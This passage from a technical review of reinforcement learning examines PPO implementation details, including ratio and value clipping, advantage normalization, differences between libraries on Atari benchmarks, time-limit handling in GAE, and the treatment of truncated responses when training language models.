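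The version without ratio clipping beat PPO-M on all three tasks. It roughly matched full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid but scored 425 points lower on Walker2d, well outside the confidence intervals. This seems to conflict with the 2017 paper, where removing the clip led to a negative average score. Learning rates may explain the difference. Engstrom and colleagues tuned each variant separately, and the best learning rates for the unclipped policy were 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for standard PPO. The smaller steps could have largely replaced the clip in limiting how much the policy changed.

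Huang and colleagues recommend checking the ratios in the first minibatch of the first pass (a minibatch is a small portion of the batch used for one gradient step). Every ratio should be exactly 1, because the policy has not changed yet. Any other value means that the program is not reconstructing the probabilities it used for sampling.

### A study of 250,000 agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, tested far more choices, implementing over 50 in one program and training more than 250,000 agents on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. In each experiment they randomly varied the settings within one group of related choices, such as normalization, and kept the rest near the standard PPO configuration. They trained each configuration with three seeds and took the median score. For each setting they reported the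 95th percentile of these scores, roughly the best score a researcher could expect from 20 random configurations.

Their score averages performance over all of training, so it favors agents that learn quickly. They also used MuJoCo 2.0, the release with the contact-force fault, so their Ant and Humanoid agents probably trained without a contact cost. All configurations shared this fault, so it should have had little effect on the rankings.

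Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried. Normalizing the value function's targets, which is related to reward scaling but leaves the rewards unchanged, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues had found that reward scaling helped on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest the results may differ because they turned value clipping off for this experiment. That fits the arithmetic above, since scaling can help simply by making a fixed clip less restrictive.

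The two studies also seem to disagree about the ratio clip, but they compared it with different baselines. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend PPO's clipped objective, which beat the alternatives on four of the five tasks, and they conclude that keeping the policy near the one that collected the data is crucial. The plain policy gradient they tested had no importance ratio, so it did not correct for reusing samples. The unclipped PPO that Engstrom and colleagues tested kept the ratio and removed only the limit on it.

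Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) offer another explanation of PPO's success in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*. They argue that PPO works well mainly because it trains its value function for more steps. With Huang and colleagues' settings for robot tasks, PPO splits each batch into 32 minibatches and makes 10 passes, which gives 320 gradient steps, while using the whole batch at once would give only 10. Wang and colleagues found that PPO failed completely on Hopper when it used the whole batch, and that its value predictions were poor. Huang and colleagues list whole-batch updates among the common mistakes in PPO code.

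That experiment doesn't isolate the value function, because the policy also gets fewer steps. Their main result is better evidence, because they changed only the number of value updates per batch. With more updates, the plain policy gradient matched or beat PPO on all the standard robot tasks they tried. They also confirmed that standard PPO breaks its ratio limit. A version that made only one pass over the data respected the limit but scored lower.

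### Normalizing advantages across a batch

PPO's standard code also normalizes the advantages, a detail missing from Engstrom and colleagues' list of nine. Before each gradient step it subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \bar{A}}{\sigma_A}$$

Huang and colleagues stress that the code normalizes advantages separately for each minibatch. The code reshuffles the data on each pass, so the same action can receive a different normalized advantage each time, depending on which other samples share its minibatch. Descriptions still differ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes normalization over the whole rollout batch, while *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) specifies the minibatch.

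If the code normalizes advantages, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor in them, so reward scaling affects the policy mainly through the value function and the reward clip. Andrychowicz and colleagues likewise suspect that the scale of the value targets matters because it changes how fast the value function learns.

They found that normalizing advantages made little difference. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, found a larger effect in over 4.3 million runs on five simulated robot tasks. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch raised PPO's score when they tuned the settings separately for each task. It also widened the gap between that score and the best score from a single configuration for all five tasks, so PPO's performance depended more on per-task tuning. Adkins and colleagues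 had turned off reward scaling, reward clipping and observation normalization by default, which may have increased the effect of advantage normalization.

The strongest case against normalizing advantages comes from language models. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) points out that advantages should shrink toward zero as the policy approaches its best performance, so that the updates shrink too. Normalization prevents this. Suppose four responses are all correct, with reward 1, and the value function predicted 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98. The advantages are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02. After normalization they are −1.41, 0, +1.41 and 0. Training now makes the first response less likely, although it is correct, only because the value function predicted its reward slightly more accurately. The weight on that update is as large as a real mistake would get early in training.

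Qi and colleagues removed advantage normalization when training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. The training reward stayed about the same, and accuracy improved on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that was not in the training data. When they restored normalization in a run on about 40,000 problems, the size of the advantages grew during training. They had already changed PPO's clip and value function, so these results do not show what removing normalization would do to standard PPO. A later section covers related problems with GRPO's normalization within a group of responses.

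### The catalogue of 37 details

Engstrom et al. and Andrychowicz et al. measured which details matter. In 2022, Huang et al. instead tried to reproduce OpenAI's code exactly and listed every detail they had to match. Their list, published in the ICLR Blog Track, has 13 core details, 9 for Atari games, 9 for robot tasks with continuous actions, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions with several discrete parts. Some are very small, such as the value of a stability constant in the optimizer. OpenAI's code sets it to 0.00001, while the default in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, is a thousand times smaller. The PPO paper doesn't mention the constant.

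OpenAI's code also changed over time. Its documentation from 2018 reports a score of about 114 on the Atari game Breakout. Huang and colleagues got about 409 with the final version, from January 2020, which is the one the catalogue describes. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a PPO implementation that cannot reach 400 on Breakout probably doesn't match all the details.

The three studies agree most clearly on value clipping. Engstrom and colleagues found no evidence that it helps, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it hurts. Huang and colleagues cite both findings but keep the clip because their aim was fidelity. They ran no ablations, so their catalogue adds no independent evidence on clipping. The studies also broadly agree that a falling learning rate helps, although Andrychowicz and colleagues measured a 15% gain on Ant and only very small gains elsewhere. They also found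 that the general initialization scheme mattered little, but that shrinking the weights of the policy's last layer raised the Humanoid score by 66%.

Value clipping is still used despite the evidence against it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) enables it by default, a setting taken from the example code of OpenSpiel, a library of games. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* also uses it and cites the catalogue for its implementation details.

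### Results outside simulated robots

Both ablation studies used only simulated robots, and Huang and colleagues object that the studies' conclusions need not hold for Atari games. The objection is reasonable, and it also applies to language models, which choose from a huge vocabulary and often receive a single reward at the end, whereas the robot tasks have small networks, continuous actions and a reward at every step.

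The ratio clip does behave differently there. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the clip stops it, while a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. In Qi and colleagues' test on 1,460 problems, PPO's training reward rose and then collapsed. Training stayed stable when they limited the change in probability instead of the ratio, but became unstable again when they relied more on the value function's predictions to compute the advantage. They found that the value function was predicting returns outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and restricting its output to that range restored stability. Unlike value clipping, this restriction can't prevent a prediction from reaching the correct value.

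*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that PPO with the ratio clip earned higher rewards and trained more stably than PPO without it on three image-generation tasks. Both versions used the same training configuration. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately, they arrived at much lower learning rates, so the image result may show only that removing the clip requires smaller steps.

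## Libraries that implement the same algorithm differently

Most researchers install a library instead of writing PPO or TRPO from scratch. Their papers name the algorithm and its main settings but often omit other implementation details. If two libraries differ in details like those the PPO audit uncovered, two papers can report results for "PPO" that come from different algorithms.

### Three versions of TRPO

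Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured how large such differences can be. They compared three implementations of TRPO: the original code, the version in OpenAI's Baselines library, and the version in the research library rllab. They trained each with the same settings and five random seeds for two million steps. The table shows the mean final score and its standard error.

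| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| original | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

OpenAI's TRPO code scored lowest on HalfCheetah and highest on Hopper, so neither task alone shows which implementation is better. The gaps between implementations are also large enough to change a comparison between algorithms. On HalfCheetah, with the same network size, OpenAI's PPO scored 2,201, which is 1,996 points more than OpenAI's TRPO but only 262 more than the original TRPO code. The 262-point gap is smaller than PPO's standard error of 323.

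*How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) points out that Henderson and colleagues did not trace the gaps to particular lines of code. They mentioned that the codebases used different optimizers for the value function, but they didn't test whether this mattered.

Chance could explain some of the gaps. In another experiment, Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of them should give a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. The experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Henderson and colleagues' own paper and every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed used five seeds or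 fewer.

Differences between random seeds are unlikely to explain the largest gap in the table, between 1,939 and 205, which is about six times its standard error. The gap between 834 and 205 is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be noise.

Henderson and colleagues also tested reward scale using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to estimate Q(s,a) and another to choose actions with high estimates. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when they multiplied every reward by a constant below 0.01, although such scaling leaves the best policy unchanged. The effect varied between tasks and changed when the network normalized the values inside its layers. They concluded that the problem probably comes from training deep networks by gradient steps. A library that rescales rewards without the user's knowledge can therefore change whether an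 agent learns.

### Five PPO libraries on 56 Atari games

In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison. They first identified 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. They then used differential testing, a software engineering method for finding differences in the outputs of several programs given the same input.

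Hundal and colleagues compared the PPO implementations in five libraries: RLlib, Stable Baselines3, Tianshou, CleanRL and Baselines. They set the same hyperparameters in each and trained five agents per library on each of 56 Atari games, a total of 1,400 runs. They scored each run by its mean reward over the last 100 training episodes. For each game they applied a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether the libraries' averages differ by more than the variation between runs of the same library would predict.

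The five libraries differed significantly in 51 of the 56 games. Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines scored far higher overall than the other two, and these three differed significantly from one another in only nine games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three should be significant by chance. Under a strict correction that divides the threshold by 56, 49 of the 51 games remain significant, but only four of the nine do: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull.

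Mean rewards in four of the games show how uneven the differences are:

| Game | RLlib | Stable Baselines3 | Tianshou | CleanRL | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.9 | 418.4 | 20.4 | 410.6 | 407.2 |
| Pong | −19.9 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| Enduro | 0.0 | 881.9 | 939.6 | 1,018.5 | 998.6 |
| Battle Zone | 3,486 | 23,426 | 3.9 | 19,256 | 20,734 |

On Breakout, the three strong libraries all pass the score of 400 that Huang and colleagues suggest as a check on a PPO implementation. RLlib and Tianshou seem to fail badly, but probably for different reasons. RLlib's agents also lost almost every point in Pong, where a game ends at 21, so they had not learned to play. Tianshou's agents were as good as the best at Pong and Enduro. Their reported average of 3.9 points in Battle Zone is probably not the actual game score, because destroying one tank earns 1,000 points and even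 RLlib's agents averaged 3,486.

### Game scores and training rewards

The likely explanation is that Tianshou's figures are not game scores. Atari training code usually puts the game inside "wrappers", layers of code that modify what the agent receives. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* documentation describes one that keeps only the sign of each reward, as PPO's standard Atari code does, and another that ends the episode whenever the player loses a life. A program that records rewards after both wrappers have acted will log the number of scoring events per life.

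This can be checked in Breakout, where the player has five lives and the wall has 108 bricks worth 1, 4 or 7 points each, for a total of 432. An agent that scores about 410 has broken roughly 100 bricks, or 20 per life. Tianshou's figure was 20.4, so its agents may have played about as well as those with scores above 400. In Pong, every point is worth +1 or −1 and there are no lives, so the wrappers don't change the score, and Tianshou's figure matches the others.

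Hundal and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and the argument for it is based on the pattern of their numbers. Two other pieces of evidence are consistent with it. Tianshou's own benchmark lists a PPO score of 283 on Breakout and includes a warning that the reward metric is not strictly the same across libraries. Its developers also told Hundal and colleagues that a misleading code example in their repository had caused the discrepancy, though the paper does not describe what was wrong with the example.

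If this is right, the libraries also differ in what they log, so two of them could train identical policies and report 410 and 20. Comparing them requires playing complete, unmodified games after training and recording the scores. DI-engine, another reinforcement learning library, does this by leaving both wrappers out of its evaluation environment.

The distinction also affects the paper's main result. Hundal and colleagues report that the three strong libraries beat a professional human tester in 50% of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. The human figures are game scores, so comparing them with clipped rewards would make Tianshou look much worse than it is. Tianshou's low figures also contributed to the count of 51 games with significant differences, although RLlib's failures alone would probably account for most of them. The nine games in which the strong libraries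 differ are better evidence of how much working implementations vary.

### Errors, defaults and tuning

Hundal and colleagues set the main hyperparameters to the same values in every library, so different learning rates or batch sizes can't explain the gaps they found. The gaps could still come from settings they did not match, rather than from errors in the code. Settings can matter this much. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged the policy network in OpenAI's PPO and changed nothing else, its HalfCheetah score fell from 2,201 to −1,180.

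Hundal and colleagues read the code of the three strong libraries and found three differences, only one of which affected the scores. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL used a version of the Atari games that stopped each episode after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, while Baselines used one with a higher limit. After they set the limit to 108,000 frames in Baselines as well, its mean reward in Atlantis fell from 2,088,141 to 848,218, close to that of the other two libraries. The significant differences between the libraries' scores in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis disappeared.

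This cause supports the objection, because the limit came from a default in the library that supplied the games, not from PPO's own code. Part of the effect may also come from the measurement. In a longer episode, a strong player can collect more points, as in Atlantis, and a weak player can lose by more. In Double Dunk, Baselines averaged −13.4 with the higher limit and −3.0 with the lower one.

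The other two differences were in how the libraries clip gradients and whether they average them across parallel processes. Hundal and colleagues turned off clipping in all three libraries and, in a separate test, turned off averaging in Baselines. The gaps remained both times, so these differences did not cause them.

Six games still differed after the change to the frame limit. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL suggested two further causes, the handling of time limits and value clipping, but the paper does not report testing either. With the strict correction, only Chopper Command still differs. Baselines averaged 914 on that game, compared with 5,519 and 6,057 for the other two, and nobody has explained the gap.

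RLlib's failure is also unexplained. Hundal and colleagues suspect a critical bug but say they may have configured the library incorrectly. A user on the forum for Ray, the project that includes RLlib, reported much the same failure in *Unable to replicate original PPO performance*. With matched settings, RLlib scored about 300 on Alien and −20 on Pong, while the three strong libraries scored over 1,000 on Alien and about 20 on Pong. In another thread, *Issues reproducing stable-baselines3 PPO performance with rllib*, a user said that RLlib's default settings had worked quite well. If so, the values chosen for Baselines may not suit RLlib. Running RLlib with its own recommended Atari settings on the same games would help show whether the cause is a bug or a bad configuration.

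The objection is largely correct about the PPO causes confirmed so far, which are a default episode length and a misleading example. Neither is a mistake in PPO's mathematics. However, Hundal and colleagues also reported a discrepancy in RLlib's version of another algorithm, soft actor-critic, and RLlib's developers confirmed an inconsistency in that code.

Even so, the libraries aren't interchangeable. A researcher who copied every hyperparameter from the PPO paper would still have had the wrong episode limit without knowing it. The library's name may not identify the code either. According to the catalogue in the ICLR Blog Track, OpenAI's maintainers added a refactored PPO called ppo2 to Baselines in November 2017 and renamed the original to ppo1. Researchers who write only that they used "the Baselines PPO" could mean either one.

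The choice of games also determines which differences a comparison can detect. Researchers sometimes save computation by testing on a small, representative subset of Atari games. Hundal and colleagues calculate that the best-known subsets would have missed six of the nine games in which the strong libraries differed.

### Repeating an earlier study with another library

Hundal and colleagues tested whether changing the library could alter a study's conclusions. They repeated three experiments from a 2017 study by Islam, Henderson and others, which recommended settings for DDPG on HalfCheetah and has more than 300 citations. They used the DDPG code in Stable Baselines3 and, like the original study, did five runs per setting.

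| Setting | Original finding | With Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | layers of 400 and 300 units were best | no better than layers of 100 and 100 |
| Reward scale | no scaling was best | no scale was better than another |
| Batch size | 128 was best | 128 was best |

Two of the three conclusions changed with the new library. Hundal and colleagues say that these outcomes "flipped", but in both cases the original winner only tied with at least one alternative. No ranking reversed, so following either recommendation would not have led a researcher to a worse setting. The recommended network still beat a third option, which had layers of 100, 50 and 25 units, but the advice on reward scale brought no gain.

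The experiment also can't show that the library caused the change. Hundal and colleagues compared their new runs with the published results and did not rerun the original code with new seeds. If the original advantage came from a lucky set of runs, it could have disappeared even with the same library. With only five runs per setting, the new experiment could also have missed a real but moderate advantage. Running both libraries with the same, larger number of seeds would distinguish between these explanations.

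In a more recent case, the faulty code is known. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that a bug in the training framework DeepSpeed had discarded most of each batch's gradients during supervised training. This weakened the baseline in several published comparisons of reinforcement learning methods. Fixing only this bug raised the baseline's average score from 48.3 to 53.4.

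## Episode endings and fading rewards in advantage estimation

Some library developers suspected that time limits caused the remaining gaps in PPO scores. Time limits affect training through generalized advantage estimation (GAE). A programmer implementing GAE must decide what follows an episode's last step and how much a late reward counts for earlier actions. Choices that work for a walking robot can fail for a language model that writes thousands of tokens.

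### How GAE adds up prediction errors

GAE starts from the one-step prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 10 for the current state, the action earns 1, and the prediction for the next state is 12. With γ = 1, the error is +3, so the step went better than expected. If we add up k successive errors, each discounted, most of the predictions cancel:

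$$\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l\delta_{t+l} = \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) + \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l r_{t+l}$$

This estimates the advantage from k real rewards and one prediction for everything after them. A small k relies heavily on the value function, which may be wrong. A large k relies on many random rewards, which makes the estimate noisy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average the estimates for all k, giving the k-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λ^(k−1). The average simplifies to

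$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The estimate is just the first TD error when λ = 0 and the full return minus V when λ = 1. A λ below 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate.

Programs compute this sum backward from the end of the batch, using a "done" flag d that is 1 if the episode ended at step t and 0 otherwise:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma(1-d_t)V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda(1-d_t)\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

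The flag appears twice. In the first formula, it removes the predicted value of the next state, because no reward follows the end of the task. In the second, it keeps the next episode's errors out of this episode's advantages, since the batch stores episodes one after another.

### When the clock runs out

An episode terminates when the task ends, for example because the robot falls. The program truncates an episode by stopping it at a time limit when the task could have continued. After a truncation, the code must still separate the episode from the next one, but it should not remove the predicted value of the next state. This requires more than one flag, because a single flag can't separate the episodes without also removing that value.

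Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and could go on forever. With γ = 0.99, the value of continuing is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the value function has learned this, the correct target at the time limit is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 and the prediction error is zero. Code that treats the limit as a termination, much as if the robot had fallen over, sets the target to 1, which gives an error of −99. With λ = 0.95, each earlier step's advantage includes 94% of the next step's, so the action ten steps before the limit gets an advantage of −54 and the action 50 steps before it gets −4.6, even though the robot did nothing wrong.

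The value function also learns the wrong values. The policy and value function usually receive no information about the time, so the same state can have a target near 100 in mid-episode and 1 at the limit. If all states look alike and the value function trains on one-step targets, its prediction settles at 1/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T)) for a limit of T steps, which is 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps and only 34 for a limit of 50. The error appears only once the robot learns to stay up long enough to reach the limit.

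*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the right correction depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the ending is real, and the policy should receive the remaining time as an input. If the limit only serves to give training more varied starting points, the code should keep the predicted value of the state where time ran out. The paper calls this partial-episode bootstrapping, where "bootstrapping" means using a prediction in place of rewards not yet seen.

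A small grid experiment illustrates the difference. Reaching the goal in one corner gave a reward of 50, and reaching the goal in the opposite corner gave 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. Three agents trained with these same rewards behaved differently. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. An agent that knew the remaining time stayed put in those cases. An agent with partial-episode bootstrapping went for the more valuable goal.

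Pardo and colleagues then tested PPO on simulated robots, with ten random seeds per task. Adding the remaining time to the inputs improved performance and stability on many of the standard tasks, especially with γ = 1, where ordinary PPO often diverged. On Hopper with a 300-step limit, the policy given the remaining time learned to leap forward just before the end to gain distance. This is a good strategy if the task really lasts 300 steps, but not if the robot is supposed to keep going.

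For tasks without a real time limit, training episodes lasted at most 300 steps and test episodes lasted up to a million. Partial-episode bootstrapping clearly beat standard PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, even when standard PPO trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. The score was the discounted return with γ = 0.99, which depends mostly on the first few hundred steps, so the improvement did not come only from staying up longer. Still, a Hopper policy trained on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

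The gap was also large in a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while test episodes lasted 1,000. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a short time limit distorts the value function most.

The same mistake can look like a fault in another part of the algorithm. An earlier study found that experience replay, which trains on stored past steps, could hurt learning badly if the store was too large. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result in a grid task with a 200-step limit, using 30 seeds. When they bootstrapped at the limit, learning became much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference. They argue that old steps became misleading because the frequency of timeouts changed as the policy improved.

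Many agents perform well despite the error. Pardo and colleagues suggest that this is because some time limits are so long that agents rarely reach them, agents can infer the time from observations such as distance travelled, and a low discount factor confines the error's effects to steps near the end of the episode.

### Two flags and the automatic reset

Early versions of Gym returned one done flag for both kinds of ending. Later versions return two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium kept the split. Code that combines them with "or" restores the original error.

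Automatic resets make the correction harder. The catalogue of PPO details in the ICLR Blog Track describes how the standard code runs several copies of a task at once and resets each copy as soon as its episode ends, so the observation returned is the first one of the new episode. If a programmer handled truncation only by setting the done flag to 0, the code would use the value of the state where the robot stands at the start, instead of the state where it was running when time ran out. It would also carry advantages across the boundary between episodes. Correct code has to save the last observation before the reset and use a separate flag to stop the advantage sum at the boundary.

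The same design makes an off-by-one error easy to make. Each step's flag records whether that step begins a new episode, so the d_t in the formulas above is stored with step t + 1. Code that used the flag stored with step t would add the next episode's value to the last action of the old episode, and would treat the new episode's first action as its last. The program would run without an error message because all the lists would have the right length.

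### Rewards that fade over long responses

The usual λ of 0.95 comes from robot and game tasks, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. When a language model gets a single final reward and γ is 1, GAE gives that reward a weight of λ^k in the advantage of a token k steps earlier:

| λ | 100 tokens earlier | 1,000 tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0059 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
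| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small weight would be harmless if the value function were accurate, because a token that made a correct answer more likely would raise the next prediction and get credit through the one-step error. But standard PPO also uses λ to train the value function, with the advantage plus the old prediction as the target. When there is no reward before the end, this target is a weighted average of the predictions for later tokens, on average about 20 tokens ahead, plus the final reward times λ^k. A thousand tokens before the end, the value function therefore learns almost entirely from its own predictions. Information about the reward can still spread backward over many updates, but early errors take a long time to disappear.

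In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in models that write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Soon after they began training such a model with ordinary PPO, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer and was unlikely to favor short responses, so they looked for the cause in the advantages.

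They found that one cause is initializing the value function from a reward model, as RLHF code commonly does. The reward model has learned to score only complete responses and tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. The value function's predictions therefore rise as the response gets longer, even if the chance of success doesn't change, and each rise counts as a positive prediction error. If predictions rise by 0.001 per token, the errors add up to an advantage of 0.02 for a token far from the end, but only 0.008 for a token with ten errors left to count.

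Yuan and colleagues argue that this preference for early tokens shortens the responses. Advantage normalization could explain why. Subtracting the batch mean would make the smaller advantages of late tokens negative, so training would discourage the tokens that appear only in long responses.

The other cause they identify is the fading reward. Their corrected version, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

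- Before reinforcement learning starts, it freezes the policy and trains the value function on the policy's responses with λ = 1, so that every token's target is the actual final reward.
- During reinforcement learning, it keeps λ = 1 for the value function but uses a lower λ, such as 0.95, for the policy's advantages, where noise does more harm.

They trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on problems from AIME, the mathematics competition. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the average percentages of problems solved in one attempt were:

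| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate values of λ | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

The paper's introduction reports an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher score comes from a run with a 16,000-token limit. When both methods have the same limit, the score rises from 5.6 with PPO to 41.9 with VC-PPO. In the 16,000-token run, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9. The two methods were almost equal on science questions and programming problems. Neither of the two causes affects GRPO, because it has no value function.

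The experiments support the diagnosis of the starting point better than that of the fading reward. After value pretraining, responses stopped getting shorter. But the 29.4 in the table equals the AIME score from another experiment, in which both the policy and the value function used λ = 1. If the two rows describe the same setup, the comparison shows that the policy needs a λ below 1, and the paper does not directly test a pretrained value function that continues to train with λ = 0.95. In that other experiment, the AIME score was 34.3 with a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3 with 0.95 and 41.9 with 0.99.

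Yuan and colleagues also claim that the policy's advantages can use any value function without adding bias. Their derivation removes the prediction V(s_t) for the current state, which is harmless, but later predictions remain inside the multi-step returns. The 2015 GAE paper shows that these predictions cause bias when they are wrong and λ is below 1. Training the value function with λ = 1 can reduce this bias by making the predictions more accurate, but their accuracy still matters.

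### Responses cut off at the length limit

A limit on response length is also a time limit. When a model reaches it in the middle of a calculation, the answer checker finds no final answer and usually gives the same reward as for a wrong one. GRPO can't bootstrap from a predicted value as PPO can, so its users must choose between penalizing the response, ignoring it and changing its reward.

In the earlier GRPO example, one of four responses was correct and the other three each got an advantage of −0.58. Suppose the length limit cut off one of those three just before it reached the correct answer. With a slightly higher limit, its advantage would have been +1.

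*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that penalizing cut-off responses can confuse a model about whether its reasoning was sound. The developers started from GRPO and added changes one at a time. Removing cut-off responses from the loss, which they call overlong filtering, raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36.

They later added a gradual length penalty that raised the score from 38 to 41. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. The penalty then grows linearly, reaching 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct response of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1. Each gain depends on the changes made before it, so neither measures how much its technique would add to a different system.

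GRPO code can remove a cut-off response either before or after computing the group's mean and standard deviation. In the example, the correct response keeps its advantage of +1.73 if the cut-off response is removed afterward, but gets +1.41 if it is removed first. The difference is greater when all the finished responses are correct and the rest are cut off. Removing the cut-off responses afterward leaves the finished ones with a positive advantage, which still favors short answers. Removing them first makes every remaining advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

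Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested filtering at four successive length limits while training a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics. Filtering helped clearly at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were too long at the start. It helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000. These were the scores after the last stage, with the longest response allowed in each test:

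| Test | Filtered, 32,000 | Penalized, 32,000 | Filtered, 64,000 | Penalized, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

Liu and colleagues explain that a generous limit cuts off fewer good responses, and that the penalty then trains the model to be concise. The differences in mathematics are small, particularly at 64,000 tokens, but they are about 3 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6. Each stage also started from the model the previous stage had trained with filtering, so the longest limit was tested only on the most trained model. The experiment therefore can't show whether filtering would also hurt a fresh model at 32,000 tokens.

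*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a similar pattern with two other models. Filtering helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens but much less at 20,000. At the longer limit, more of the cut-off responses were repetitive text that would never have ended, which deserves a penalty. Surprisingly, filtering reduced the share of such loops among cut-off responses, even though it removed the direct penalty for them.

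According to Gupta and Joshi, the evidence shows that filtering helps at short limits but not at long ones. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an exception. About 40% of responses initially exceeded its 8,000-token limit, yet penalizing them made the model use fewer tokens and preserved its ability to improve in later stages with longer limits. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of filtering in their 8,000-token stage to the large share of cut-off responses. Skywork's share was even larger, so this explanation alone can't account for the different results.

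Some developers penalize cut-off responses on purpose. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) uses a short limit as a simple way to train a model to write less, and reports a 71% improvement in token efficiency with a limit of 8,192 tokens. However, the penalty falls mostly on problems that may need long reasoning. More than 75% of the model's responses to AIME problems exceeded that limit, compared with 15% for the easier MATH500 set.

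Filtering out every cut-off response also creates a problem, because the model can keep writing without being penalized. In experiments with coding models, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that filtering more of these responses made outputs grow faster toward the limit. Filtering all of them made performance rise quickly, then decline rapidly. Selective filtering, which still penalized cut-off responses that were repetitive or already wrong, made training more stable and led to higher final performance than filtering all of them or none.

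The average training reward rises both when more responses finish in time and when more of the finished ones are correct, so it doesn't distinguish between these two effects of a penalty. Skywork's developers logged the share of cut-off responses and the accuracy of the finished ones separately. In their run with the 8,000-token limit, the accuracy of finished responses began to improve only after about step 100.

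## Reproducing an RLHF pipeline detail by detail

Such errors can occur in more places in an RLHF pipeline than in a robot task. The code must fit responses of different lengths into one array, find where each response ends, score it with a second network and subtract a KL penalty. Two projects led by Shengyi Huang, who also led the catalogue of 37 PPO details, rebuilt OpenAI's early pipelines and recorded the details they had to match.

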